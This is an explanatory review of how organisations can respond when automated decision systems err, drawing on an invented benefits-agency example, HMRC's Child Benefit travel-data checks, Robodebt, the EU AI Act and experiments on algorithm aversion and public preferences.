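# How people want organisations to respond when automated decision systems make errors

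## What an organisation can do after an error

Many organisations now use automated decision systems, software that makes decisions about people or cases or produces the scores on which those decisions are based. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, universities to sort applicants, and governments to check benefit claims. Driverless cars use them to steer and stop. These systems make errors, as did the people who used to do the same work. After an error, the organisation must decide whether to keep using the system, change it, suspend it or abandon it, much as an employer must decide what to do about an employee who has made a bad mistake. Researchers in psychology, law and computer science have studied which of these responses people want, and whether they hold software and staff to the same standard.

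An invented case makes the choices easier to compare. A benefits agency pays housing support to 50,000 households and wants to catch claimants who hide earnings. Each month, its system compares a claimant's wages with the usual amount. If the wages have roughly doubled, the system treats the extra as pay from an undeclared second job, flags the claim as fraud and suspends the payment. Claimants who are paid every four weeks have thirteen paydays in twelve months, so one month contains two, and the system flags honest claimants with only one job. If 2,000 of the households live on four-weekly wages, the system wrongly suspends payments to all 2,000 within a year.

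Without the automated system, 40 officers at the same agency would each check the claims of 1,250 households. If one officer made the same mistake, assuming that two wages in a month meant a second job and suspending the claim, the claimant would get the same letter and miss the same rent payment. If workers paid every four weeks were spread evenly across the caseloads, this officer would wrongly suspend 50 households' claims a year.

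An apology and a payment are enough for some wrong suspensions, such as those caused by an officer typing a wrong digit or an employer filing one corrupt payroll record. These are one-off errors, and nothing suggests that the next case will go wrong too. A systematic error, such as the four-weekly mistake, will recur in every similar case until someone changes the system. An organisation can rarely tell which kind of error it has made from a single complaint, but it often can from a pattern among the complainants.

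Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), encountered such a pattern in 2025, when it used airline passenger records to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the records misrepresented people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and over the land border, because no airline recorded their return. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and that 744 of them, or nine in ten, turned out to be eligible (Marks, 2026). Across the whole exercise, about six in ten of the claimants investigated were eligible.

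### The two lists of responses

The agency has five options for the system and four for the officer, and they line up only roughly.

| What the agency wants | The system | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| To carry on as before | Continue | Keep |
| To stop the error and keep the decision-maker | Repair | Retrain |
| To stop for now and perhaps resume | Pause | No exact equivalent |
| To give the task to another decision-maker | Replace | Reassign or dismiss, and pass on the cases |
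| To end the decision-maker's work for good | Withdraw | Dismiss |

Repair means changing the system's rules, data or model (the formula that turns facts about a claim into a score) so that it stops making the error. Changing one rule, so that the system compares earnings over four-week periods instead of calendar months, might fix the four-weekly mistake. A pause stops use of the system temporarily, with the intention of resuming under stated conditions. It requires a fallback, meaning a person or system that decides cases in the meantime. Withdrawal ends use of the system permanently. Replacement gives the task to another decision-maker, either of the same kind (a new program for an old one) or a different kind (officers for a program, or the reverse). Withdrawal and replacement usually go together because the work still needs doing, though the agency could also decide that this particular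 check was not worth having.

Reassignment is the only response to a staff member's error that has no equivalent for software. An officer who misreads payroll records may be very good at interviewing claimants. A program that scores claims for fraud has no other use inside the agency, although its supplier may sell it elsewhere.

Organisations' actual decisions fit the list for systems fairly well. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 systems whose critics had called for their abandonment. Owners had abandoned 24 of them. The study sorts the outcomes into repair, no change, abandonment by the owner's choice and abandonment forced by law or policy, with no separate category for a pause. Many owners tried repair first and abandoned the system later. The researchers chose cases that had already attracted a campaign and left a good public record, so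 the figures don't show how often organisations withdraw faulty systems in general.

One case described by Johnson and colleagues shows that repair can be hard to distinguish from replacement. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside investigators found flaws in the model, and Epic's second version used completely different inputs and predicted a different target. Johnson and colleagues count this as a repair. A hospital could just as reasonably consider it a new system under the old name, and would then want to test it as a new system.

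European law also lists responses. Under *Article 20* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a provider who has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". Bringing a system into conformity is a repair, and disabling it could serve as a pause or a withdrawal. The duty falls on the provider, so an agency that bought its software would depend on the seller for some of these steps. The duty also does not yet apply to systems like the agency's. The Act's Annex III covers software that public bodies use to decide who may have benefits, and the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

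An organisation may combine responses from both columns of the table. HMRC told its auditors that it used no automated decision-making and that staff made every suspension, but data matching raised the suspicions. By October 2025 it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, many of them eligible. At the end of that month it paused new enquiries. It repaired the process by bringing back, in simpler form, a check of payroll records that would have cleared many people before any suspension, and it trained its temporary staff to carry out the check. The National Audit Office records that enquiries resumed in March 2026 under a cap of 50 new cases a week, with a month for claimants to prove eligibility before HMRC stopped any money. Marks wrote that the exercise had returned to normal operation by early September.

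### Where the parallel breaks

The most obvious difference is scale. The system in the invented agency decides every claim, so its mistake affects 2,000 households, while the officer's affects 50. The other thirty-nine officers also provide a check of sorts, because a claimant who asks for a second opinion may well get a different one, whereas running the program again on the same records produces the same flag.

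People can also cause errors on this scale. If the agency's handbook told all forty officers to count wages by calendar month, they too would suspend 2,000 households between them. Something similar happened at HMRC. Its pilot had included the payroll check, but staff at a workshop in May 2025 decided to drop it from the start of the process, because the experienced staff who were to do it had been delayed and the temporary staff lacked the judgement it required. Their decision applied to every claimant in the exercise. An error spreads when many decisions follow a single rule, as they always do in an automated system.

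A repair spreads in the same way, because once the agency corrects the program, every copy and every later claim benefits at once, whereas talking to one officer improves only that officer. Whether systems are therefore easier to correct than people is a separate question. Harmful changes spread just as fast. Between HMRC's pilot and the full exercise, the period covered by the data matching grew from the last 12 months to the last five years. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the exercise had begun, because the rate of matches looked the same as before. One result was a greater risk of enquiries about children born after the supposed absence.

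An officer who is dismissed loses a wage and perhaps a career, so dismissal can serve as a punishment, which withdrawing a program cannot. In any survey on the subject, a respondent who would withdraw the system but keep the officer may trust the officer's judgement more, or may trust both equally little but not want anyone to lose their job over 50 letters.

A survey that offers "retrain" as an answer for both the officer and the system is offering two different responses. Retraining an officer means giving further instruction. A supervisor can explain four-weekly pay in five minutes, and a sensible officer will probably then ask about people paid weekly, who have the same problem in months with five paydays. Retraining a model means fitting it again on new data. If those data include last year's suspensions still labelled "fraud", the new model can learn the same mistake. Retraining may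 also change the model's scores for claims unrelated to the error. If the system runs on written rules, the organisation has to rewrite the rule instead.

### The decision-maker, the people harmed and the people responsible

An error raises three separate questions that are often treated as one: what happens to the decision-maker, what happens to the people it harmed, and who is held responsible. Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used automated data from the tax office to falsely accuse welfare recipients of owing the government money. About 125,000 of the people it harmed will share A$475 million from a class action, but payment is due before the end of 2026, years after the scheme stopped (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). On responsibility, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced in March 2026 that two of the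 six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Both findings concerned misleading other officials, one during preparation of a Cabinet submission and one during an Ombudsman's investigation, rather than the faulty calculation itself.

A remedy is what an organisation does for the people already harmed, as distinct from what it does to the system. The agency could repair its program perfectly and still leave 2,000 households short of a month's rent. Johnson and colleagues found that when a system had been used and then abandoned, most owners never reviewed its earlier decisions. The researchers know of no case, for instance, in which rejected job applicants had their CVs screened again.

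Correcting a decision may leave some of the damage in place. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), a study of line calls in tennis, notes that electronic review can reverse a wrong call of "out" but cannot bring back the rally that the call interrupted. Similarly, when a family has borrowed to cover a suspended payment, receiving the arrears later does not undo all the harm. The National Audit Office's *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails* argues that compensation can never fully undo the harm and that a scheme has to do more than calculate and pay a sum.

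HMRC's response can be divided in the same way. It repaired the process and restarted it cautiously. It apologised to the people it had wrongly suspended, backdated their payments, and by April 2026 had also paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. Responsibility was harder to assign because HMRC had never put a single senior official in charge of the exercise. Its chief executive ended up explaining what had happened to the Treasury Committee, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee announced its own hearings to follow the audit.

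### How researchers measure what people want

Most of the evidence on preferences comes from two kinds of experiment. One is the vignette experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as who made the error. For example, half the participants might read that a program wrongly flagged 50 valid claims, and the other half that an officer did. Everyone then says what the agency should do. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to that detail. Some experiments also vary whether the story presents a human or an automated system as the established decision-maker for the task, known as the conventional decision-maker.

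In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between two profiles, such as two ways of checking claims, whose features all vary at random. The features might include who decides, how often errors occur, what the check costs and whether a claimant can appeal to a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants pick 58 per cent of the profiles with a right of appeal and 42 per cent of those without. The other features balance out across the two sets, so the gap of 16 percentage points shows how much a right of appeal raises the average chance that a profile is chosen.

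Both methods record what people say about a story, and *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists the relation between hypothetical situations and real life among the field's open questions. Vignettes about errors have a further weakness, which is that readers fill in what the story leaves out. If readers learn only that 50 claims went wrong, they may assume that the program will keep making the mistake and that the officer, once told, will not. Unless the story states whether the error will recur, the difference between the groups may therefore reflect both feelings about software and reasonable guesses about the future.

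Algorithm aversion means preferring a human decision-maker to an algorithm that performs as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) included that last condition in the subtitle of their paper *Algorithm Aversion*, "People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err". Sunstein and Gaffe point out that the term is sometimes also used when nobody knows which performs better, and even when the human does, in which case the preference seems sensible. They also describe the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, and a narrower idea they call asymmetrical forgiveness, which means reacting more negatively to an algorithm's error than to a person's.

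A claimant who wants the agency's program switched off may not be averse to algorithms in the strict sense, because the program wrongly suspends every household on four-weekly pay and thirty-nine of the forty officers do not. A test for aversion would have to give the program and the officers the same record and the same prospect of improving, then measure whether people still chose the officers.

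## Keeping or replacing the decision-maker after the same error

No study appears to have fully tested public preferences by describing the same error, made by either a program or an officer, and letting people choose from every response open to the agency. The comparison therefore has to draw on several experiments that each offered two or three options, nearly always keeping the decision-maker or giving its work to another. None of the main experiments let people choose to repair or pause the system, the two steps HMRC took with its Child Benefit checks.

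### Confidence after a visible error

The experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name were about forecasting. In the first of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers and predict how well real business students had done on their course. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each of those forecasts within five percentiles of the true result.

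In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, with about 2,370 participants, people who had seen a model make forecasts had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform a human. In one study the human forecaster was another participant, so people's faith in their own judgement cannot fully explain the result. The researchers argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their example, most drivers would shrug off a slower route to work that they had chosen themselves, but many would stop trusting a satnav that had suggested it.

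These participants had money at stake when they chose whether to replace a decision-maker with one of the other kind. They could not adjust the model or ask for a better one. The model and the humans also made different errors, and the model's were smaller on average. Vignette experiments involve no money at stake or real forecasts, but they can hold the error constant. They also reflect the public's position, since the public usually hears about a faulty system without having used it. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) studied such third parties and describes the reactions to erring algorithms as robust.

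### When the algorithm is the established method

People usually compare a new algorithm with the humans who have always done the job. If they treat the algorithm's error more harshly, it may be because the algorithm is a machine or because it is new to the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, separated the two explanations in two vignette experiments with 1,199 people in the United States.

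The 594 participants in the first experiment read about a state commission that was reviewing college admissions. Half read that human officers conventionally assessed applications at the college, and half that an algorithm did. Three details established the convention: the method had done the job for the past ten years, 85 per cent of the field used it, and the system could not function properly without it.

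The commission then tested one decision-maker on 100 old applications, including 30 from students who had failed to graduate. The decision-maker had to pick out those 30 and missed 16 of them. In a two-by-two design, the researchers varied whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, and whether it was the conventional choice or a newcomer. The test result was the same in all four groups. The second experiment, with 605 participants, repeated the design for a loudspeaker factory, where the human analyst or the algorithm missed 12 of 30 defective speakers.

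Participants rated how serious the mistake was, how much it worried them, and, from 1 to 6, whether the organisation should keep its conventional method. They then chose between humans and algorithms for the future. The table shows the share who chose the kind of decision-maker that had erred and its average retention score, with higher scores meaning more willingness to keep it.

| Who made the error | Admissions: recommended | Admissions: retention | Loudspeakers: recommended | Loudspeakers: retention |
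|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, as the convention | 55.5% | 3.62 | 48.3% | 3.54 |
| Algorithm, as the newcomer | 10.8% | 1.86 | 6.0% | 1.59 |
| Algorithm, as the convention | 19.3% | 3.03 | 30.7% | 2.77 |
| Human, as the newcomer | 18.0% | 2.48 | 7.2% | 1.88 |

When humans were the conventional choice, participants showed the usual preference for the human. They were about five times as likely to recommend the erring human as the erring algorithm in the admissions story, and eight times as likely in the loudspeaker story. When algorithms were the conventional choice, the gap disappeared in the admissions story and reversed in the loudspeaker story. Tariq and colleagues call this aversion to whichever option is not the established one "alternate aversion", and conclude that it explains part of what researchers had taken for a dislike of algorithms.

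The figures support a large effect of convention, but they do not show that people treat humans and algorithms alike when both have the same standing. The near tie of 18.0 and 19.3 per cent compares an established algorithm with a human newcomer, so the algorithm's advantage as the incumbent offsets the human's advantage as a human. Organisations more often have to respond to an error by an established officer or an established program, which the first and third rows compare. In that comparison the human still did better, by 36 percentage points in the admissions story and 18 in the loudspeaker story.

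Being established also helped the human more than the algorithm. It raised the share of people who recommended the human by 37 percentage points in the first story and 41 in the second, compared with 9 and 25 points for the algorithm. An agency that has used its fraud-detection program for ten years can therefore expect more patience after an error than one that installed its program recently, though probably less than it would get for an officer with ten years in the job.

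Only one of the eight groups had a majority in favour of keeping the same kind of decision-maker after an error. Across all the groups, about a quarter of participants recommended keeping it, so most wanted a change after either kind of error. The error rates were high, at 53 and 40 per cent of the cases the test was meant to catch. People might respond quite differently to a system that errs in one case in a hundred.

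Ratings of seriousness and worry, averaged into one score out of 6, changed much less than the recommendations did. With humans as the convention, the algorithm's admissions error scored 5.01 and the human's 4.23. With algorithms as the convention, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60, so people still rated the algorithm's error as worse. The pattern was the same in the loudspeaker story, where the algorithm's error scored 5.36 and the human's 4.68 with humans as the convention, and 5.16 and 4.93 with algorithms as the convention. Tariq and colleagues suggest that condemning an error requires no sacrifice, whereas getting rid of an established method does. If so, the anger expressed to an agency after an error is a poor measure of how many people want the system withdrawn.

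### How much weight the result can bear

Participants always rated whether to keep the conventional method, whichever decision-maker had failed the test. When the newcomer had failed, the researchers reversed the scale so that the score would refer to the newcomer. The newcomer algorithm's retention score of 1.86 therefore means that participants rated keeping the human officer at 5.14 out of 6 on average. They were declining to replace a colleague who had done nothing wrong, which is a different decision from removing a program already in use.

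Only the two groups in which the conventional method failed answered a direct question about whether to keep the decision-maker after its error. On a six-point scale, the human scored 3.62 and the algorithm 3.03 in the admissions story, and 3.54 and 2.77 in the loudspeaker story. People leaned towards the human by 0.59 and 0.77 points, less than the gaps of 1.76 and 1.95 points between the human and the algorithm when humans were the convention.

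Long use, wide use and dependence always appeared together in the description of the conventional method, so the experiments cannot show which of them mattered. Someone who reads that a college cannot function without its admissions algorithm, for example, has a practical reason to keep it, even with no attachment to the familiar. Tariq and colleagues accept that participants may have assumed that change would be expensive, or that a method in use for ten years must work reasonably well. They defend combining the features because established methods usually do have them. That fairly describes many organisations, but it leaves open what people would want for a program that is old, common and easy to switch off.

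Participants also knew the test result of only one decision-maker. Those who rejected the algorithm were choosing human officers of unknown accuracy, and may have reasoned that anyone would miss fewer than 16 in 30. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Opinion on Fairness and Efficiency for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, gave respondents performance figures for both options, which is the better way to study such a choice.

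The lack of a repair option probably matters most. Participants could not say that they wanted the college to keep its algorithm and fix it, or to keep the officer and retrain them. Adding these options might affect responses to the algorithm and the officer differently. *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic* (Sun and Cryder, 2020) found that people trusted algorithms more than humans after both had corrected similar errors. Some participants who rejected the algorithm might therefore have accepted a repaired one, and the gap between human and algorithm could shrink.

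Tariq and colleagues did not preregister either experiment, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. This calls for some caution about choices they made afterwards, such as merging two ratings into one and reversing part of another. It matters less for the recommendations, which were a simple choice between two options. When humans were the convention, the gaps of 45 and 42 points were far too large to put down to chance in groups of about 150, and they appeared in two different stories.

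It is harder to judge whether the result would hold outside the panel. All the participants worked on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had approval ratings of at least 99 per cent from earlier jobs. None of them stood to lose a college place or a month's rent. The experiments show that a few sentences about what is normal can strongly shift people's answers, but the percentages are not estimates of what claimants would want from a benefits agency.

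### Another person or the other kind

Another limit of the recommendation question is that it lets people choose only between humans and algorithms. Someone who thinks that one officer is hopeless but that officers in general do the job well can't express that distinction. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) had earlier asked about the two kinds of replacement separately. Participants who read about a person rated how far they agreed that the person should be replaced by another person, and how far they agreed that the person should be replaced by a robot or an algorithm. Those who read about a machine rated whether it should be replaced by another machine and whether it should be replaced by a person.

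The book reports experiments with 5,904 people in the United States, also recruited through Mechanical Turk. The researchers randomly assigned each person to stories about either humans or machines, and each person judged seven or eight stories. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version of a story. The book charts the answers about replacing the decision-maker and describes their direction in the text, so the results are best read as a pattern across many stories.

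Four of the stories were road accidents in which a car driven by a person or by software hit a pedestrian or a dog. In two, the victim ran in front of the car, and in the other two, the car swerved to avoid a falling tree. Participants liked the human driver more than the software and thought the human's action was more morally right. They were also more likely to say they would have done the same when the driver was human. They rated the accidents as slightly more harmful when software was driving, and tended to see the software's action as slightly more intentional.

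In another group of stories, a tsunami was approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm could either save half of them for certain or try to save everyone with a 50 per cent chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants judged the politician much more favourably than an algorithm that had made the same choice. When the decision-maker took the safe option, they judged the two almost equally. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people credit a politician who fails with having tried to do the right thing, but regard an algorithm that fails as defective.

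People judged unfair treatment differently. The researchers wrote 24 stories about job screening, college admissions, pay rises and policing. In half of them, a new manager, recruiter, police squad or automated counterpart treated Hispanic, African American or Asian people unfairly, and in the other half it corrected earlier unfairness. Participants thought the unfair humans were more responsible than the unfair machines and acted more intentionally. In several stories, particularly those about admissions and pay for African American and Hispanic people, they also considered the human's action more harmful and less moral.

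Participants agreed that another person should replace the unfair human, but preferred not to give the job to an algorithm, just as they had in the accident stories. Hidalgo and colleagues call this paradoxical. The slides for Hidalgo's (2021) talk on the book describe a starker comparison, in which participants were slightly more willing to have a human replace a machine that had made a process fairer than to have a machine replace an unfair human.

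The answers look less contradictory if people attribute a person's error to that individual but treat a machine's error as evidence about machines in general. They would then want to replace a biased manager with a better one, but after a faulty algorithm they would doubt the next algorithm too. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their results for another story, in which a human cleaner or a cleaning robot wiped a bathroom floor with an old national flag. Participants condemned the human more and liked the human less, yet they were more willing to replace the robot with a human than the human with a robot.

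The preference for another manager could instead partly reflect convention, an effect that Tariq and colleagues later measured. Humans do most recruiting and policing, and the job-screening story begins with a company replacing its human resources manager with either a new manager or an algorithm, so the algorithm was the unfamiliar choice. No experiment described here combined the two designs by asking which kind of replacement people wanted after a long-established algorithm had erred.

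If an officer at the invented benefits agency appears to have suspended claims out of prejudice, dismissing that officer and appointing another would match what these participants wanted. Replacing the officer with a program would not, even if the program treated every claimant equally. If the agency's program makes the error, people who have lost faith in programs altogether may find a new one from another supplier inadequate.

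### Judging people by intentions and machines by outcomes

Hidalgo and colleagues sum up their results in the principle that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They derived it from more than 27,000 individual judgements. For each one, they used the participant's ratings of harm (H) and intention (I) to predict how morally wrong the participant considered the action (W), with all three on a scale from 0 to 1. They fitted the same equation separately to the judgements of humans and of machines:

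W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃(H × I) + a term for each participant's general severity + an error term

For machines, the estimated weights were 0.368 on harm, −0.156 on intention and 0.354 on the product of the two, which captures the extra wrongness of harm that someone meant to cause. For humans, the weights were 0.208, −0.142 and 0.540, respectively. Harm by itself therefore counts for much more in judgements of machines, while the combination of harm and intention counts for more in judgements of humans.

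When nobody meant any harm (I = 0), a rise in harm from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the predicted wrongness of a machine's action by 0.22 and that of a human's by only 0.12. When the action seems fully intentional, the same rise adds nearly the same amount for both, 0.43 for the machine and 0.45 for the human. The four-weekly mistake at the benefits agency is near the unintentional end, so the equation predicts that as more families miss their rent, opinion will turn against the program faster than against an officer who made the same innocent mistake.

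The researchers also found that people tend to see human actions as either deliberate or accidental, while their ratings of machines fall in between. People can therefore excuse a human almost completely for causing an accident, but not a machine, and they suspect that a human who discriminates wanted to. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues similarly found in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023) that people attributed less prejudice to machines than to humans.

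Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that the principle is a simplification. Participants rated harm and intention themselves, and both ratings changed when the story featured a machine instead of a human. Someone who already disapproved of an action may have rated it as more harmful for that reason, in which case the weights do not show what caused the disapproval. The researchers call their working assumption "heroic", a term statisticians use for assumptions they make without believing them. The evidence on unfairness is also weaker than the principle implies. In the book, the researchers attribute the harsher judgement of unfair humans mostly to differences in perceived intention, but Hidalgo writes in his slides that intent is not a strong predictor of judgement in the fairness stories.

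The equation also predicts only moral disapproval and has no term for what should happen to the decision-maker. In the flag story, participants blamed one cleaner more but were less willing to replace that cleaner with the other kind, so stronger disapproval does not always come with a stronger wish for replacement.

### Where the double standard appears and where it does not

People who depend on a decision often say they expect more from a machine than from a person. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much readier to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from software. They felt that to err is human, and most thought that technology should make no mistakes in healthcare. Psychologists call this expectation of flawless performance the "perfect automation schema", according to *Trust Formation, Error Impact,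 and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*. Two interviewees gave the different reason that a software fault could recur across many patients, whereas one radiologist might miss a few cases in a day. Their argument would justify treating the software differently even if they expected no more of it than of a doctor.

Hospital workers gave similar answers in a survey described in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, after an AI tool for reading X-rays had failed in their own hospital. They would tolerate fewer errors from AI than from human readers. When scoring knee arthritis, the tool had made errors in 13 per cent of cases in an outside test, and human readers in 10 to 14 per cent. The staff would therefore have tolerated the tool's error rate in a person. RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* also found that Americans judged algorithms more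 harshly than humans for identical decisions about employment and unemployment.

Other experiments show no such penalty, or even the reverse. In Sele and Chugunova (2024), *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could delegate a prediction to an algorithm or an equally accurate human, and chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. This can be consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' argument that people may trust an algorithm until they see it err. But it means that a preference for humans after an error cannot simply reflect an existing dislike of algorithms.

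People can also be too lenient with a machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* reports a preregistered experiment in which education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected mark was 22 per cent further from the objective one under the AI label, so they left more of the error in place. When the score was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. These experts had to notice the error themselves, whereas the participants in Tariq's and Hidalgo's experiments read about errors that were already established. An organisation could therefore have staff who let the system's mistakes through and a public that wants the system removed once those mistakes become known.

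In 2015 Malle and colleagues reported that people blamed a human repairman for diverting a runaway train to kill one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 711 participants and did not find this pattern among the roughly half who read the original story. In that group, 31 per cent thought the human's decision wrong whether he diverted the train or not. For the robot, the figures were 21 per cent if it diverted the train and 27 per cent if it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The other participants read that the lone miner was the repairman's father or the robot's builder. In this group, 39 per cent thought it wrong for the human to divert the train and 20 per cent thought it wrong for him not to, while the robot's choice again made no clear difference. The story concerns a deliberate choice between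 deaths and not a mistake, but the results suggest that a striking difference between humans and machines in one sample may not appear in the next.

The subject matter and wording of a question also affect the answers. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* compared algorithms with human experts in judging job applicants, healthy behaviour and the risk of reoffending. Overall, participants expected about as many errors from algorithms as from experts, and whether they allowed algorithms or experts more errors depended on the field. In *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, trust after an identical mistake averaged 64.7 when the researchers called the system "AI" and 60.2 when they called it an "algorithm". This difference is small compared with the effects in Tariq's experiments.

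Part of the reaction to errors may also be ordinary learning from evidence. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants offered an average of 27 cents to use an AI tool for drawing diagrams after seeing it make one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce the offers significantly more than errors on hard ones, although people who expect machines to be flawless might find easy-task errors especially alarming. The experiment had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have lowered their offers for a human illustrator at the same rate.

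## Deciding whether to continue, pause or withdraw the system

An organisation often has to decide whether to stop a faulty system before anyone has repaired it or knows how long a repair will take. New cases keep arriving, and the system will repeat the error if it continues to decide them. If the organisation stops the system, someone else has to decide those cases or people have to wait. Surveys can show which failures most damage public confidence, and how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. They are less useful for deciding whether to stop now or later, because the main experiments did not include a pause as an option.

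### What turns people against a system

Schiff, Schiff and Pierson compared three kinds of failure in an online experiment with 1,460 American adults in June 2019, reported in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*. Each participant read about a program that a local public body used to estimate risk. For half of them, it was a child's risk of abuse or neglect, and for the other half, the risk that a defendant released without bail would miss the trial. Some descriptions added that the program was biased, some that officials could not see how it reached its results, and some that it left people without a responsive human to deal with. A control group read a description that mentioned no failure.

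Participants then used sliders from −10 to 10 to rate how they felt about the government's use of the program, how much they trusted its decisions, and how it would affect the quality of the service. The table shows how much each failure changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Failure described | Feelings about use | Trust | Service quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
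| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

The last two figures in the bottom row could be due to chance. The three failures ranked in much the same order for both programs, and for liberals and conservatives.

None of these ratings measures whether people think the program should stay in use. The rating of feelings about its use comes closest, but a drop of 1.5 points on a 20-point scale would not necessarily turn a mild supporter into someone who wants it switched off. Schiff and colleagues took the program's adoption as given and did not compare it with a human official, so their results do not show whether a biased official would have been rated any better. They also did not test a plain miscalculation such as the four-weekly mistake at the invented benefits agency. That mistake could still become a story about bias. If most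 of the claimants paid every four weeks came from one ethnic minority, a journalist could accurately report that the program was suspending that minority's payments.

The severity of the harm presumably matters too, but the evidence is indirect. Hidalgo's equation links greater harm to stronger disapproval but doesn't cover whether people want to stop the machine, and Schiff's experiment did not vary how badly the failure hurt people.

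A failure can also damage confidence in systems that had no part in it. The results on accidents and unfairness suggested that people treat one machine's error as evidence about machines in general. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this directly in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half that a person had. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate.

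The average was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The gap was again about half a point in a sample matched to the US population and among people with a background in technology. *The AI Double Standard: Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One* (2024) extended the question from mistakes to immoral acts.

Longoni and colleagues think the gap arises because people see algorithms as alike. Participants rated algorithms in such jobs as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people in the same jobs (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in expected failures. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the gap. It shrank when participants were told that different states hired different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. Their rating of the second algorithm's chance of failing then fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly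 different from the 4.45 for a person. The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only made an initial calculation and a person made the final decision.

An agency with one faulty program could reassure people by explaining how its other programs differ, if they do. If one supplier built two programs that read the same payroll data in the same way, people are right to suspect the second when the first fails, and the agency should check it for the same mistake.

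Longoni and colleagues asked people whether they would apply for benefits, though not whether a state should stop using its algorithm. In a study of disability payments, participants rated their reluctance to apply in their own state at 3.15 out of 7 after reading about another state's faulty algorithm, and at 2.63 after reading about a person who had made the same errors. Among parents and pregnant women asked about family assistance, the figures were 3.97 and 2.93. These ratings measure intentions, and people in real need may apply anyway. If some do not, running a discredited program does harm that is not included in a count of wrong decisions, because people who never apply receive no decision.

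### When people can see how well each option performs

*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment in which about 9,000 Americans chose between decision-makers after seeing their performance figures, whereas Schiff's and Longoni's participants reacted to a failure they had read about. The experiment covered courts deciding whether to jail defendants before trial and banks deciding on loans. Each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers. Every profile gave three randomly varied figures: the rate of crime by defendants wrongly released (or of default on loans granted), the share of white people wrongly jailed or refused, and the same share for minorities. Some respondents compared two humans, some two algorithms, and others one of each.

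When respondents chose between a human and an algorithm, they chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points in the court setting and 4.3 in the loan setting, although the researchers had drawn the figures for both from the same ranges. Better performance could outweigh this preference. In the court setting, respondents were as likely to choose an algorithm as an otherwise identical human judge if the crime rate under the algorithm was 8 points lower.

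The researchers' estimates can be applied roughly to an organisation whose program errs in 8 per cent of cases and whose staff err in 5 per cent. In the loan setting, cutting wrongful refusals by three points for both groups raised a profile's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, far more than the preference for humans did. In the court setting, the same cut in wrongful jailing raised it by about 4 points, less than the preference for human judges did. Accuracy may therefore matter more than the preference for humans in lending, but less in decisions that affect people's liberty.

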